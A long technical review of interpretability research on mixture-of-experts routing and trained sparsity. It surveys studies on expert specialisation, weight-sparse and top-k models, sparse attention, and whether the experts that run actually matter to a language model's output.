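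*Towards an empirical understanding of MoE design choices* (2024) compared trained routers with frozen ones, which training never adjusts. When the routers chose experts for a whole sequence at once, both kinds produced similar assignments. When a trained router chose experts for each token separately, the experts showed no specialisation by topic. If a frozen router produces much the same record of active experts as a trained one, that record can't depend much on what the trained router has learned about topics.

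*OpenMoE* considered several explanations for its router's choices. Most experts did not specialise in a source, such as books or code, or in one of four programming languages. But Japanese and Korean text tended to go to the same expert, and simplified and traditional Chinese to two others. The token's identity explained the choices best. The token "ed" went to the same few experts whether it ended "preferred" or "led", and "can", "will" and "would" were all among the top tokens of expert 31. These routing patterns formed very early in training and persisted after the developers changed the training data.

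This is the most damaging result for activity records, because a record that depends only on the token repeats what an engineer can already read in the text. But the OpenMoE model was weak even for its time, scoring 26.2% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing gives 25%. Later work has also narrowed the finding. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026) found that the word "apple" in everyday and coding contexts activated largely the same experts in the first layer of gpt-oss-20b, but the overlap shrank in later layers. The paper attributes the *OpenMoE* result to insufficient training. *Layer-wise MoE Routing Locality under Shared-Prefix Code Generation* (2026) also found that routing depends mainly on token identity in the input layers and clearly depends on context in the middle layers.

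*RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) measured how well the token alone predicts which experts run in gpt-oss-20b. It scored the predictions with F1, which combines missed selections and false alarms into a number from 0 to 1. The score was 0.47 in layer 4 and 0.30 in layer 12. Most of what the router does in the middle of a current model therefore isn't predictable from the token alone.

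Muennighoff and colleagues found more specialisation in OLMoE-1B-7B than the earlier studies had found in other models. For each source of text, they measured how often each expert was among the eight that ran for a token. If experts were chosen at random, each would run for 12.5% of tokens. On specialised sources such as arXiv and GitHub, many experts ran much more or less often than that, and one expert in the first layer ran for nearly all arXiv tokens. Experts were used much more evenly on general web text. The same test on Mixtral gave results close to chance. Muennighoff and colleagues suspect that Mixtral's developers built its experts from copies of one existing model, which would have left them too similar to specialise much.

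They also measured how often each expert was the first choice for each vocabulary item. In layer 7, one expert's typical tokens included "Jesus", "Quran" and "pray", another's included family words such as "brother" and "daughter", and a third's were largely place names and nationalities. In later layers, which expert was selected depended more on the token the model was about to produce than on the one it had just read. A record from those layers could therefore provide information that the text doesn't, at least until the next token appears.

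Vocabulary also explained some of the differences between sources. GitHub and arXiv often activated the same experts in layer 7, and one of these specialised in measurement terms such as "sq" and "GHz", which are common in scientific papers and probably in code. The apparent specialisation by subject was at least partly a response to particular words, as with expert 21 in *OpenMoE*.

Newer counts still disagree about how much experts specialise by subject. Lasy and colleagues repeated the Mixtral analysis on gpt-oss-20b with about ten million tokens from 16 parts of the Pile. For each expert and each source, they divided the source's share of the expert's tokens by its share of all tokens, the same ratio as the strength of the clue described above. Some experts strongly preferred GitHub or arXiv, but most ratios in all three layers they examined were close to 1. *DBES* (2026), a benchmark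 for expert specialisation, found that coding prompts in Qwen3-235B were concentrated on a few experts, medical prompts were moderately concentrated, and science prompts were spread fairly evenly. How much a record reveals about the subject seems to depend on both the model and the subject.

### A standing committee of experts

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, went further and argued that a small group of experts receives much of the router's weight whatever the subject. They studied OLMoE-1B-7B, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which runs 6 of 64 experts plus two shared ones. They sorted the 57 subjects of MMLU into nine domains, such as mathematics, the humanities, and law and business. For each question they recorded the router's weights for all the experts at the last token. They averaged these weights within each domain and listed the top experts.

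The lists were nearly the same from one domain to the next. Wang and colleagues measured the overlap as the number of experts on both lists divided by the number on at least one. For example, two lists of eight that share seven experts score 0.78. The average score was about 0.87 in all three models, although the lowest score in Qwen3 was 0.53.

The experts that rank consistently high across domains, called a "standing committee", numbered between one and five in each layer. In one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, four experts received 70.5% of the routing weight, but the share was often much smaller, and in OLMoE it never exceeded 44%. Tokens such as "Which", "Suppose" and "the" reliably activated committee members, while technical terms went to a varying set of other experts.

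Wang and colleagues tested whether the committee mattered by blocking its members in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, one layer at a time. The share of correct answers fell from 39% to 12% when they blocked members in an early layer, 9% in a middle layer and 3% in the last. The model also gave no answer to more than a third of the questions, up from 3%. They acknowledge that they did not block random experts for comparison, so the drop may partly reflect what happens when any heavily used expert is removed.

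Committee members in a record would reveal as little about the subject as shared experts do. But measuring at the last token probably exaggerates the effect. Multiple-choice prompts tend to end with the same few words, such as a request for the answer, so the routers may have been responding to the format. The finding is also hard to reconcile with the even use of experts that Muennighoff and colleagues found in OLMoE across whole web texts.

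Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis of DeepSeek-V2-Lite on web text in ten languages and again found small committees with large shares of the weight, but most of the members were different. In the 14 layers they report, only 8 of the 28 committee places went to an expert that was also on the exam committee for that layer. That is more than the one or so expected by chance, but far from a single committee for all text. If an engineer does find such a group, comparing coding prompts with other tasks, as Kiruluta's argument suggests, would easily remove it from the list and leave the experts whose use varies.

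### Coarse labels and bare counts

Defenders of specialisation reply that these studies looked for the wrong thing. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE Interprets MoE*, object that the researchers chose the categories in advance, so a count can only show whether the model divides its work along the same lines. A handful of labels such as "code" and "math" is also too coarse for a layer with dozens or hundreds of experts. The labels apply to whole collections of text, although the router chooses experts for each token, so the count treats every word of a mathematics problem as mathematics even if most of the problem is a story about people buying fruit. Most of these studies also counted how often an expert ran and ignored how much it added to the layer's output. Wang and colleagues only partly avoid this problem, because they used the router's weights but not the experts' outputs.

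A small image experiment supports the point about categories. In *Exploring Expert Specialization through Unsupervised Training in Sparse Mixture of Experts*, Nikolic, Oguz and Psaltis (2025) trained a network to reconstruct 350,000 sketches of five kinds of object. One version sent each sketch to an expert according to its label, and another learned its own grouping. The learned grouping worked best with about seven experts and had a reconstruction error of 15.7, compared with 16.6 for the version that used the five labels. The extra experts may account for some of that gain. The learned groups also correlated strongly with the labels, at 0.80, so the human categories were still relevant, though imperfect.

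An expert that is active about equally often across broad subjects may therefore have no particular role, or it may have several narrow ones spread across those subjects. Lasy and colleagues favour the second reading, which they call superposed specialisation. If they are right, experts do specialise, but the sceptics have a stronger case that the record explains little, because listing an expert as active doesn't show which of its roles was in use.

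Ordinary training also doesn't reward a router for following human categories. In *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers* (2026), models trained only for prediction spread each task across many experts, as did models trained to balance the load between experts. When the training objective also rewarded sending each task to its own expert, most of a task's tokens went to one expert, and accuracy stayed about the same.

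## The case that sparsity must be trained in to be readable

Some researchers accept much of the sceptics' evidence but attribute it to how developers train models. According to the survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), developers typically optimise a router to spread work evenly across experts, not to make its choices meaningful. If training pushed a model to use a few parts with clear roles, a list of the parts that ran might explain much more.

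These researchers also hope to do without SAEs. Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2025) point out in *TopK Language Models* that when an SAE has no feature for a concept, an analyst can't tell whether the SAE missed it or the model never represented it. A model whose own parts were readable would avoid this problem. In the post *a research bet on sae like expert architectures*, a researcher who is building such models describes the goal as "interpretability as a structural property of the model".

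### Where the zeros go

Training can put zeros in a model's weights, activations or attention. Leo Gao of OpenAI distinguishes the first two in *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*. Activation sparsity means that each feature is active only occasionally, while weight sparsity means that most weights are zero, so most features have no direct connection to most others.

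A zero weight is zero for every input, so a map of the nonzero weights is fixed and can't show which parts of the model ran for a particular token. Activation sparsity does produce the kind of per-token record that Kiruluta describes.

Sparse attention produces a per-token record too, but it lists edges, meaning pairs of a head and an earlier token, instead of channels.

### Weight-sparse transformers

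The best-known attempt to train a readable model uses weight sparsity. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the others to zero. They gradually kept fewer weights, until only about 1 in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. So few connections make it hard to spread a concept across many channels.

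They also limited activations, though much less severely, leaving about one in four active. Their models therefore have an activity record, but it is fairly long.

To measure readability, they wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two possible next tokens. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit, or set of parts, that could do the task without the rest of the model. They gave every part a switch and tuned the switches to keep both the error and the number of parts low. Switching a part off fixed it at its average value over the training text, which is called mean-ablation. The target was a loss of 0.15, equivalent to a probability of about 86% for the correct token.

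The circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted text equally well. Removing only a circuit severely damaged performance on its task, so the circuit was necessary as well as sufficient.

Gao and colleagues studied three circuits by hand, spending about a day on each. In one task, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One channel in the first feed-forward layer responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. In layer 10, an attention head uses the first channel to find the opening mark and copies the second channel's value to the current position, where it determines which mark the model predicts. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges.

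In another task, the model must close a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list is nested. One head averages a bracket-detecting signal over the text so far and writes the result to a single entry of the residual stream. The size of this entry represents the nesting depth, and a second head applies a threshold to it to determine whether the list needs two brackets.

If this explanation is right, the average should shrink in a very long list until the model mistakes a nested list for a flat one. Gao and colleagues tested such lists on the unpruned model, and it made this mistake, as did dense models of similar ability. A correct prediction about new inputs is better evidence of understanding than a small circuit, because a small circuit can still misdescribe the model.

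Activity records leave out the sizes of activations, so they would show that this entry was on but not how deeply nested the list was. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that some features carry information in their size as well as in whether they are on.

The weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues also had difficulty going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models readable, and they don't expect the method to produce a frontier model.

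The researchers tried to use a sparse model to explain a dense one. They trained the two together, along with small networks, called bridges, that translate between their activations. In one test, they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change back into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to produce a single quotation mark. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect.

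An accompanying post, also called *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, describes the circuits as "global rather than datapoint dependent", meaning that each circuit explains how the model does a task in general. An engineer trying to explain a wrong answer would still need to find out which circuits the model used on that prompt, and the activity record could at most suggest candidates.

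### Whether the circuits belong to the model

Pruning might find a circuit that performs a task differently from the full model. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, tested this with two-layer models trained on simple stories. On two of three tasks, the sparse models again had smaller circuits than a dense model. On the third, only some did, and the difference was smaller.

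Drori then tested the pruning method on a nonsense task: completing sentences such as "when leo went to the woods" with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with more than 95% accuracy, although there was no reason for the full model to have learned such a rule. A sensible version of the task, with "he" and "she" as the answers, needed about 10 nodes.

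Some parts also behaved differently after pruning. One head in the full model attended strongly to the name in the sentence, but in the pruned circuit it attended equally to every token. Another part distinguished questions from statements in the pruned circuit but not in the full model.

The most serious failure involved sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", where the correct pronoun depends on the first name. Drori pruned the model using only sentences in which the two people had different genders, so a circuit could also get the pronoun right by choosing the opposite gender to the second name. Many circuits did this, and they failed when both people had the same gender. The full model was right on 81% of those same-gender sentences, so it must have been using the first name.

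Drori replaced ablated parts with zero instead of their average value because this gave smaller circuits. Using the average, called mean-ablation, would have needed about 100 nodes for the "he" and "she" task, but Drori suspects it might have been more faithful. Drori blames the pruning method for the problems and leaves open whether weight-sparse training itself is promising. One commenter had seen similar problems in parameter decomposition, which splits a model's weights into simpler components, and suggested letting an adversary choose which unused parts to ablate.

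These results weaken the evidence from circuit size more than the evidence from the bracket task, where Gao and colleagues confirmed their prediction on the unpruned model. They don't affect the accuracy of an activity record, which comes from the full model. But a circuit found by switching most of the model off may not correctly explain that record.

### Describing one weight at a time

In a follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked whether a short description could specify when a single weight matters across all kinds of text, without using task circuits.

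The researchers removed one weight from the model and noted the passages where its predictions changed most. A language model read those passages and wrote up to 100 candidate rules as short Python functions, such as "the current token is 'import' or 'from'". To score each rule, the researchers removed the weight everywhere and restored it only where the rule held. They also tried restoring it only where the rule did not hold.

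Suppose removing a weight raises the model's loss by 100 units. Restoring it only on tokens where the rule holds recovers 80 units, and restoring it only on the other tokens recovers 10. The score is the smaller of 0.80 and 1 − 0.10, which is 0.80. A weight passed if its best rule scored at least 0.75 and held for no more than half of all tokens. The second condition excludes rules too broad to be informative.

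The strictest version of the test required a rule to keep working on ten new samples of text. In the sparse Python model from Gao and colleagues, 15% of the nonzero weights passed, as did 9.6% in one of Drori's sparse models. Only 1.5% passed in Drori's dense model and 0.4% in Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model. With one new sample, 9% and 5% had passed in these two dense models, so most of their apparent successes depended on which text the researchers happened to use.

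Drori's two models are the fairest comparison because they share an architecture and training text. The Python model may have an extra advantage, since simple rules about tokens suit code well. A single weight also tends to have a larger effect in sparse models, which makes it easier to measure, but Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim report that the sparse models still did better among weights of similar importance.

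Even in the best model, 85% of the nonzero weights failed the strict test. Some of these weights may have roles that the rules could not express, because a rule could refer only to nearby tokens, not to meanings or the state of a longer passage. Using a different language model to write the rules changed the pass rates by up to about 30 percentage points, although the four models ranked in the same order. A successful rule describes when a weight matters but does not describe what the weight computes.

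One channel in the Python model suggests that even a channel with a clear role can be too coarse a unit. It responded mostly to numbers, so a reader of the activity record might label it "digits". But it had nine nonzero input weights, and the best rules for them separated one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers, among other cases. A list of active channels would not show which of these inputs had activated it.

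### Keeping only the largest activations

Top-k language models are closer to the records at issue, because the set of zero entries changes with every token. Takahashi and colleagues trained models based on the Llama architecture in which all but the last two layers keep only the 64 largest of the 1,024 or 2,048 entries in the token's vector. They introduced the limit gradually over the first fifth of training. In the 24-layer model with 2,048 entries, a complete list of which entries are active takes about 1.1 kB per token.

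The units on this list are entries of the residual stream, not feed-forward channels. An entry keeps its position from layer to layer, so an analyst can follow it through the model and through training. For example, entry 894 came to respond selectively to the word "work", only in the lower layers during the first 1,000 training steps and later in nearly all layers.

Takahashi and colleagues measured how specialised the entries were by calculating the entropy of each one's activity across the 32,000 items in the vocabulary, where lower entropy means a narrower spread. Most layers of the ordinary models scored roughly between 8 and 9.5, while the top-k layers scored between 6 and 7.

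Much of that drop could come from the top-k rule itself. If only 64 of 2,048 entries can be active, the average entry is active for about 3% of tokens. An entry that responded equally to a random 3% of the vocabulary would score about 6.9, assuming natural logarithms, even though the words had nothing in common. A second, more informative measure of whether an entry's preferred words have similar meanings fell from about 4.3 to between 3.0 and 3.7.

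Takahashi and colleagues ran steering experiments to test whether the entries affected the output. They added a constant to one entry at every position and had the model continue "Once upon a time". Raising an entry they had labelled "number" produced a stream of number words, and raising the "work" entry produced a rambling passage about a power plant and its engines. These entries clearly influence the text, but the researchers chose and labelled them by hand and gave only a few examples, so the experiments don't show how many entries have a nameable role.

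The models also lost more ability than the paper's description of them as "competitive" suggests. In the 24-layer model with 2,048 entries, perplexity on held-out text rose from 9.3 to 11.6. Accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, fell from 64% to 33%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four answers. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, fell from 37% to 28%. A few other scores held steady or rose slightly.

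Cetin and colleagues, by contrast, made their model's feed-forward channels even sparser with almost no loss of accuracy. Restricting the residual stream may reduce performance more because every later layer depends on it. The choice of which activations to make sparse therefore affects performance as well as readability, and those that can be made sparse with the least loss of performance may not be the easiest to interpret.

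### Sparse attention after training

Sparsity can be trained into an existing model. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) did this in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* by training models further to use fewer attention edges.

Each possible edge has a gate that is either open or closed. The gate between positions i and j is open with probability σ(qᵢ·kⱼ), where qᵢ is the head's query at position i, kⱼ is its key at position j, and σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The head multiplies its usual attention weights by the gates, so a closed gate gives a weight of exactly zero. Training reduced the expected number of open gates as far as possible while keeping the model's prediction loss below a fixed limit. When the loss rose above that limit, the procedure automatically reduced the penalty on open gates.

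GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, kept 0.22% of its edges, and OLMo-7B, which has 7 billion, kept 0.44%. The loss rose slightly, from 3.48 to about 3.50 in GPT-2 and from 2.25 to about 2.29 in OLMo, and OLMo kept most of its performance on standard benchmarks. The extra training took one or two weeks on a single graphics processor, which is much less compute than weight-sparse training requires.

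The record is short enough to read. GPT-2 has 144 heads, so 0.22% is roughly 10 to 20 open edges per token in a 64-token text. The exact figure depends on whether the percentage includes later positions, which a token can never attend to. The original model has thousands of edges per token, all with weights above zero.

Draye and colleagues next measured how many heads and edges each model needed for particular tasks. They used pairs of prompts that differed in one detail, such as a year, and had different right answers. They ranked each component by how much the model's preference for the right answer changed when they replaced the component's activity with its activity on the altered prompt. Then they counted how many of the top-ranked components it took to account for 90% of that preference. To copy a sequence of letters, the sparse GPT-2 needed 9 heads and the original needed 61. On the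 other tasks, the sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer edges.

Most of the simplification therefore happened inside heads that went on running, where a list of active heads would miss it.

Idle heads are easier to recognise in the sparse GPT-2 than in the original. In an example sentence about two people in an office, several heads in the sparse version had hardly any open edges. Heads in ordinary models often put most of their attention on the first token of the text, and the original GPT-2 did this through most of its layers. The sparse version had almost stopped doing this by layer 5.

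The exact zeros also cut the time for a later analysis from several hours to several minutes per prompt. Draye and colleagues traced how features in one part of GPT-2 influenced features in another, which normally means checking every edge that could carry the influence. They could skip the closed edges, which can't carry any. This is direct evidence that a record of inactive parts can help an investigation by ruling things out.

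But the sparse model is a poor guide to the original. The most important heads in the two versions of GPT-2 overlapped by only 40% to 50%. Individual edges overlapped by 5% to 10%, compared with 2% to 5% for randomly matched heads. Draye and colleagues see this difference as the purpose of the method, since they wanted the model to reorganise its computation. An engineer therefore gets the benefit only by deploying the sparse model. The feed-forward layers also stay dense, so the record doesn't cover them.

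### Experts designed to be read

Designers of mixture-of-experts models have tried to make the experts easier to interpret. In *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) began with small models that predict chess moves, because the board provides a known set of facts to look for. For each fact, such as whether a knight stands on a certain square, they found the channel that predicted it best. Coverage is the average F1 score of these channels.

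Wider layers had higher coverage. Of two models with a similar total size, the one whose feed-forward layer was 16 times as wide as its token vector scored 0.53, while the one with a layer 4 times as wide scored 0.45, even with the help of an SAE. Making the activations sparser usually raised coverage too, but the sparsest models were not always the best.

MoE-X combines width with sparsity. It has 8 experts and runs 2 for each token. The channels inside the experts use ReLU, which cut the average number of active channels from about 4,091 to 166. The router uses the average and spread of each expert's weights to estimate which experts would have the fewest active channels for the current token, and selects those. It is therefore designed to choose experts for sparsity rather than for the subject of the text, and the channels are the units meant to be readable.

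Yang and colleagues compared MoE-X with other designs that use the same number of parameters per token. The table also gives each design's reconstruction score, which measures how well someone can rebuild the whole board from the channels.

| Chess model | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Dense GPT-2 design | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| The same design with ReLU | 0.312 | 0.581 |
| Switch, a standard expert model | 0.424 | 0.734 |
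| MoE-X | 0.428 | 0.840 |
| Monet, first version | 0.312 | 0.528 |
| Monet, second version | 0.283 | 0.482 |

These results only partly support the view that sparsity must be trained in to be readable. Switch was designed for efficiency, yet its coverage almost equals MoE-X's. MoE-X's special design mainly improved reconstruction, and nearly all of that gain came from ReLU. Experts with ReLU already scored 0.829 without the new router. Designers of fast models also use ReLU to get exact zeros, though it lowered both scores in the dense model.

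Yang and colleagues tested MoE-X on ordinary text by asking a language model to describe what activates a channel and then to judge, from the description alone, which passages would activate it. The smaller MoE-X did about as well as an SAE on the smallest GPT-2. The larger one did better, but the comparison is uneven because it uses 555 million parameters per token and that GPT-2 has 124 million. MoE-X does have the practical advantage of not needing a second network, which can distort a model's activations. Running GPT-2 through the SAE raised its perplexity on web text from 22.8 to 31.6, while the smaller MoE-X scored 19.4.

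*Monet* (Park, Ahn and colleagues, 2025) takes the opposite approach and uses a very large number of experts. It aims to get experts that each handle one concept by making the learning of an SAE-style dictionary part of the model's training. According to an independent explanation, each layer has about 250,000 experts, and developers can selectively remove a capability, such as knowledge of biology. To make so many experts practical, the design builds each from a pair of smaller pieces. With 512 pieces of each kind, there are 262,144 possible pairs.

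A list of such small experts could be far more specific than a list of 4 out of 32. But in the chess test, both versions of Monet scored below the plain dense model. Yang and colleagues suspect that this is because the experts share pieces, which prevents them from working independently. Yang and colleagues designed a competing system and used small chess models in their test, so it doesn't settle how readable Monet is on ordinary text.

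Critics also object that such designs need more experts than is efficient for a given amount of computation. *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (2025) found that adding experts increased the efficiency advantage over dense models within the range it tested. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) cites work by Tian and colleagues in which dividing the experts more finely improved efficiency only up to a point. The findings are compatible because one concerns the number of experts and the other their size. Monet has 250,000 very small experts per layer, so the objection is plausible, but extending either result to that scale would be speculative. The objection doesn't apply to MoE-X, which has only eight experts.

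### Small models and different yardsticks

The experiments are hard to compare, because each group measured readability in its own way.

| Work | What is mostly zero | Record for each token | Measure of readability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Weights | Only from a mild limit on activations | Size of the circuit for a task |
| Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim | Weights | Not used | Share of weights with a reliable rule |
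| Takahashi and colleagues | Entries of the residual stream | Yes | Spread over words and meanings |
| Draye and colleagues | Attention edges | Yes | Heads and edges needed for a task |
| Yang and colleagues | Experts and the channels inside them | Yes | Match with chess positions, accuracy of descriptions |

A model can do well on one measure and badly on another. A circuit with few heads is easy to draw, but each head may still have several roles. Adding ReLU to the experts moved even the two chess scores in opposite directions, raising reconstruction from 0.734 to 0.829 and slightly lowering coverage from 0.424 to 0.418. Ranking the methods by the size of the improvement each paper reports would therefore be a mistake.

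Most of the models are also tiny by current standards, and the tasks are simple ones such as closing quotation marks, matching pronouns or copying letters. Only the attention method has been applied to a model with 7 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues suggest that more capable models might perform complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description". If so, sparse training would make such a model's simple behaviors readable but not its most important abilities.

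Evidence from ordinary models suggests that sparsity doesn't always have to be trained in to be readable. Arora and colleagues found that the computation of existing language models can be described as sparsely with feed-forward channels as with SAE features, although nobody had trained those models to be readable. *The Expert Strikes Back* found that channels inside ordinary experts are less polysemantic than channels in dense models, so routing that developers added for efficiency may also make models somewhat more readable. The experiments on trained sparsity are good evidence that training can improve readability further. They are weaker evidence that sparsity added for speed reveals little, because only the chess study compared a design made for efficiency with one made for readability, and the efficient design came close on one of the two scores.

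## Does a part that ran also matter to the output?

Suppose two active parts write to the same entry of the residual stream, one adding 3 and the other subtracting 3. Removing either one alone changes the entry by 3, but removing both leaves it unchanged, so whether the first part matters depends on whether the second is also removed.

Skipped parts can matter too, and a list of the active parts doesn't show how much. Suppose a method skips a thousand channels, each of which would have changed an entry of the output by 0.01. If the changes all have the same sign, the entry is off by 10. If their signs are random, most of them cancel and the error is typically about 0.3, which is 0.01 × √1000.

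It therefore helps to distinguish selection, contribution and need. A method selects a part by running it. The part's contribution is what it adds to the computation. A part is needed if removing it would change the output. In the first example, the method selected both parts and each made a contribution of size 3, but each is needed only while the other is present.

Partial cancellation is common in real models. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng et al., 2026) compared the vectors that different layers add to the residual stream, averaging over about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral, neighbouring layers tended to add opposing vectors. Their cosine similarity averaged about −0.2, where −1 means exactly opposite. At that similarity, if the two vectors are equally long, the second cancels about a fifth of the first.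 Layers further apart did not show this opposition, nor did GPT-2 or the Phi models.

The opposition was absent early in training and grew as training went on. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's output, the next layer adjusted its correction to match. They suggest that layers add candidate features and that the following layers remove the unsuitable ones. A record of active parts would include both the parts that added a feature and the parts that removed it, without distinguishing between them.

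### How much each expert adds

Zhuo and colleagues, who object that counts of selected experts ignore what each expert adds, measured the contributions directly. Their method relies on the way an expert layer combines its experts. For one token, the layer's output is

y = Σⱼ gⱼuⱼ

where uⱼ is the output vector of expert j, gⱼ is the router's weight for it, and the sum runs over the experts that ran. An SAE trained on these outputs has a fixed vector wᵢ and a constant bᵢ for each feature i. If the feature is active, its activation is

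fᵢ = wᵢ · y + bᵢ = Σⱼ gⱼ(wᵢ · uⱼ) + bᵢ

The split in the second step is exact because the dot product with a sum is the sum of the dot products. Each term gⱼ(wᵢ · uⱼ) is one expert's contribution to one feature.

An expert with a low router weight can contribute more to a feature than one with a higher weight. Suppose one expert has a weight of 0.3 and its output has a dot product of 1 with the feature's vector, while another has a weight of 0.1 and a dot product of 9. Multiplying each weight by its dot product gives contributions of 0.3 and 0.9.

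Zhuo and colleagues applied this to layers 4, 30 and 46 of Qwen3-30B-A3B, which runs 8 of its 128 experts for each token. They trained an SAE with about a million features for each layer and collected statistics on 1.5 billion tokens. For each token they sorted the eight router weights from largest to smallest. For each active feature they did the same with the eight contributions, expressed as shares of the total. The averages for layer 30 were:

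| Position in the sorted list | Router weight | Share of the contributions to a feature |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.231 | 0.512 |
| 2nd | 0.169 | 0.185 |
| 3rd | 0.137 | 0.115 |
| 8th | 0.074 | 0.005 |

The two columns are sorted separately, so the expert with the largest weight isn't necessarily the largest contributor. The smallest of the eight weights is about a third of the largest, but the smallest contribution is about a hundredth of the largest. Treating all eight listed experts as jointly responsible for a feature would usually be wrong, and accounting for the router's weights would correct the mistake only slightly.

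The other seven experts may still be useful. The SAE keeps 100 features active for each token, and different experts can be the main source of different features. The table shows that individual features have few sources, but every expert on the list could still matter to some feature.

To see whether the same experts kept supplying the same features, Zhuo and colleagues averaged the shares over all the text. They call an expert dominant for a feature if its average share is at least 20%. At layer 30, 62.1% of the features had one dominant expert, 23% had two, and 13.6% had none. In the other two layers, about 90% or more had one or two. "Dominant" is a strong word for this threshold, because a feature's only dominant expert could supply a fifth of it and many others the rest. But if all 128 experts contributed equally, each would supply less than 1%.

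The experts' contributions also reveal themes that are hidden when we look only at which experts were selected. GPT-5.5, a language model, wrote short descriptions of features sampled from each expert's dominant set. It classified 86.7% of the descriptions for expert 50 as about Java development, compared with 1.9% of a random sample from the other experts. These labels may not describe a whole expert well, but the contrast is far larger than counts of selected experts usually show.

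Expert 72 is the clearest case of a theme that a record of selected experts would miss. The tokens with the most router weight for this expert are words such as "the", "and" and "of", but its features concern algorithms and data structures, along with exercise and health. One feature is active only at the "<=" sign in the loop condition of a binary search. A list of the tokens sent to expert 72 might include the "<=" sign, but it wouldn't show that the sign came from a binary search. Even after the researchers removed the five most common words and gave more weight to tokens characteristic of the expert, the algorithms theme was barely visible.

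These results come from one model, and the SAEs describe it imperfectly. At layer 30, the SAE did not account for 25.1% of the variance in the layer's output. SAEs can also split one concept over several features or merge part of one feature into another. The share calculation also leaves out negative contributions. If one expert adds 5 to a feature and another subtracts 2, the first expert's share is 100% and the second's is zero. Zhuo and colleagues left out negative contributions because an expert that suppresses a feature completely makes it inactive, so any count of them would miss the strongest ones. On average, between one and two of the eight experts at layer 30 made no positive contribution to a given active feature.

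The study's largest gap is that nobody removed any experts. The study shows which expert supplied a feature of one layer's output, but later layers might ignore or cancel that feature. Zhuo and colleagues hypothesize that removing an expert mainly affects the features it dominates, and they leave this for others to test.

### From activity to effect

In *From Observation to Intervention*, Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026) tested whether statistics about an expert's activity predict the effect of removing it. They studied OLMoE-1B-7B, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, and ranked experts by four statistics engineers use to decide which experts to delete: how often an expert runs, the average size of its output, its average router weight when it runs, and how much its activations vary. At each of 200 tokens, they removed the highest-ranked active expert and measured how much the model's prediction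 worsened. Then they restored it and removed the lowest-ranked one.

Engmann and colleagues tested whether removing the expert that a statistic ranked higher did more damage, as it should if the statistic tracked importance. They found no reliable difference in any of 60 combinations of statistic, layer and model. The router's weight for the particular token did better, but only in the last layer of OLMoE, where the effect was small. Each test used 200 tokens, so they could have missed weak relationships. They also did not test a measure like Zhuo and colleagues', which is based on what an expert adds to particular features.

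Most of the experts that run in OLMoE's early and middle layers seem to matter little to the output. Engmann and colleagues removed the seven highest-weighted of the eight active experts at a single layer. In the layers they tested up to layer 9, this raised the average loss by less than 0.083, or less than 9% in perplexity. In the last layer, it raised the loss by 0.431, or about 54% in perplexity. A record of which experts ran in the early layers would therefore mostly list experts that the prediction didn't need, at least as long as every other layer ran in full.

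The choice of experts still matters. *Training-Free Halving of Activated Experts in Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) changed a model's routing while keeping eight experts active. Ignoring the router's weights but keeping its choices raised perplexity by 49.7%, while choosing experts at random raised it by 1,667%. Unlike the removal test, random choice adds the outputs of unsuitable experts and lets errors accumulate over the layers. The two findings are consistent if the chosen set is much better than a random one but contains a lot of duplication.

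Tests of single experts have given mixed results. *What MoE Routing Controls* (2026) removed one expert that the model had selected for a concept, such as religion or clock times, and compared the damage with that from removing a matched expert unrelated to the concept. It found no reliable difference over 64 prompts per concept. For clock times, the model gave the right kind of token a probability of 99.98% before the removal, which left little room for change.

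*Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) found clear effects from zeroing experts in a model with hundreds per layer. For the prompt "The patient was diagnosed with a serious", zeroing the highest-weighted expert in one layer cut the probability of "brain" from 15.6% to 3.9%. This is one of the largest effects in the study, so it shows that a selected expert can matter a great deal, but not how often that happens.

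The router's choice of experts may be the least reliable guide to which experts matter on the tokens that an engineer most wants to understand. Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared the experts that routers chose with other sets of the same size in *When Are Experts Misrouted?*. When the model was confident about the next token, the router's preferences matched how useful the experts were. On uncertain tokens in hard reasoning problems, its preferences didn't indicate which experts were useful, and some sets it hadn't chosen were better. This held in four models, including gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-30B-A3B. Yoon and colleagues attribute the mismatch to training, which scores only the experts that ran and so never compares them with the alternatives.

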